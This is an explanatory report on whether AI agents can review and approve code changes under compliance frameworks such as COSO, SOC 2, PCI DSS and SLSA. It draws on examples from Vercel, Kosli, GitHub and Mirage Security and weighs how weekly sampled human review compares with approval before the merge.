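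COSO recommends human checking "proportionate to the risk being addressed". It suggests keeping AI assistance separate from the authoritative decision where mistakes would have serious consequences. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*, from April, similarly advises companies to match human review, approval and separation of duties to the risk of each use. This advice supports risk tiers like those at Vercel and on the Claude Code team, though it doesn't establish that any particular tier can do without a person.

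The COSO paper accepts "independent validation steps (human or automated)" for AI-related changes, which in context appear to be changes to AI systems, such as a new model or prompt. The passage is therefore weak support for letting AI approve ordinary code, and the paper leaves conventional change management to existing guidance.

COSO advises companies to separate the ability to configure an AI system from the authority to approve its output. In one example, an AI agent posts accounting entries automatically when its confidence is above a threshold. Several parties must approve any change to the threshold, and people check a sample of entries afterwards.

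The paper also distinguishes between using an AI system and relying on it as evidence. If an AI's approval is management's only proof that the refund code was checked, management is relying on the AI. The company should then record the prompt, settings and model version, explain how it samples the results, and keep enough evidence for an auditor. If a person repeats the check on a sample and documents the result, COSO expects less evidence about the AI.

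A record of approval doesn't show how thorough the review was. Kosli, which sells software for tracking compliance, uses an AI reviewer on its own code. Its written control requires a reviewer other than the author and a record of the review, and the wording didn't have to change for an AI. But the control rested on an unstated assumption that the reviewer read the whole change. One change of 715 lines in 15 files went through six rounds of review, and in later rounds the AI was still finding problems that had been there since the first. An auditor who looked only for an approval after round one would have found nothing wrong.

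### Testing Vercel's claim

Vercel argues that compliance frameworks require a well-defined program for managing changes, "not specifically manual peer review". This is a fair reading of SOC 2, the only framework Vercel names. The claim also holds for code review under PCI DSS, though less clearly for approval, and it is wrong for SLSA's fourth level. Vercel reports that it remained compliant with SOC 2 throughout its trial, but it cites its own head of compliance and no outside auditor.

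Vercel's process could also fail PCI DSS because an automated review under that standard has to look for vulnerabilities, and Vercel's classifier only rates risk. If the standard covered the code, Vercel would need a vulnerability scanner in addition to the classifier.

The company's argument about evidence is stronger. Many approvals used to come without comment, but every change now has a written risk assessment. Vercel also tracks reverts, rollbacks and the classifier's accuracy each week, so an auditor can see whether the process is working. However, the assessment explains only why the model rated a change low-risk. It doesn't show that anyone besides the author wanted the change, which is part of the purpose of approval.

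### One engineer and two AI agents

Suppose an engineer at the online shop asks an AI agent to let customers claim refunds for 60 days instead of 30. The agent writes the change, a second agent approves it, and the engineer merges it.

The first agent wrote every line, but the engineer decided what the code should do and so is also an author for the purposes of control. GitHub treats changes made by its own AI agent this way. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, an approval from the engineer who requested the change doesn't count towards the number required, and another reviewer must approve it. Without that rule, engineers could approve their own changes by having an AI write the code.

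The second agent is the approver, and the engineer's decision to merge doesn't add a second opinion. Since September, GitHub has let administrators count Copilot's approval towards the required number of approvals and choose which files it may approve. The announcement doesn't exclude changes that Copilot wrote. With the setting on, Copilot might supply the approval that the engineer isn't allowed to give.

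No independent person takes part, but the second agent may be independent of the engineer, depending on who controls its instructions. If the engineer can edit them, the engineer can in effect approve the change alone. If only the security team can edit them, the engineer would have to get a harmful change past a reviewer they can't adjust. Even then, the two agents could miss the same bugs if they use the same model.

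| Rule | Does this process satisfy it? | What would make it safer to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Possibly, if the company's written controls allow it | Someone other than the engineer controls the second agent |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, if the code affects the accounts | Doubtful under the usual wording of controls | An authorised person who didn't request the change approves it |
| PCI DSS, if the code is covered | Probably for review, uncertain for approval | An authorised person who didn't request the change approves it |
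| SLSA level 4 | No | A second trusted person agrees to the final version |

If an agent starts the work itself, as Claude Tag can, an engineer who reads and approves the change is an independent reviewer. A second human would still have to agree to the change for the process to meet SLSA's fourth level, because the agent isn't a trusted person.

### Mirage Security's weekly review

Mirage Security replaces human approval of each change with three controls: AI approves low-risk changes, people approve any change to the criteria for "low-risk", and a person reviews the merged changes each week.

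Requiring a person to approve the language model's written criteria prevents an engineer from quietly loosening them to get a change through. This follows COSO's advice on settings, and ISACA recommends requiring a second administrator's approval before anyone changes important repository rules. Meta's one-time approval of programs for mechanical edits works well because each program makes the same edit every time. But a person who approves criteria for a language model can't foresee every change the model will judge to meet them.

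The weekly review restores some of what the company loses by skipping human review before the merge. The reviewer can notice that the AI has misjudged a kind of change, ask why someone made an odd change, and learn what is happening in the code. If the reviewer records the results, the company also has evidence about the AI that doesn't come from the AI. ISACA lists monthly or quarterly checks of the repository log among good practices, though those checks are meant to find unauthorised merges and may not involve reading the code.

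A review after the merge can't prevent harm that has already happened. If changes merge evenly through the week and go live immediately, a faulty one runs for an average of three and a half days before a weekly review. That delay is tolerable for a misaligned button but not for a leak of customers' addresses, which removing the change can't undo.

The rules also differ on when the review must happen. PCI DSS requires it before release, so a weekly review counts only if the company holds each release until the review is finished. SLSA's fourth level requires agreement before the change enters the protected branch, so a review after the merge can't satisfy it. A SOC 2 auditor might accept a weekly review as part of a set of controls.

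How much a weekly review catches depends on how many changes the person reads. Suppose a company merges 200 low-risk changes a week. Reading them all at five minutes each would take nearly 17 hours, about as long as reading them before the merge, so the only saving would be that changes no longer wait for review. If the reviewer reads a random 20, a single harmful change has a 10% chance of being among them. An engineer who slipped in one harmful change every week would have a 65% chance of being caught within ten weeks (1 − 0.9¹⁰), assuming the reviewer recognised any harmful change in the sample. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to catch repeated mistakes but is unlikely to catch a single act of sabotage.

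The reviewer should choose the sample after the changes merge, so that authors can't predict which ones a person will read. Someone else should review the reviewer's own changes.
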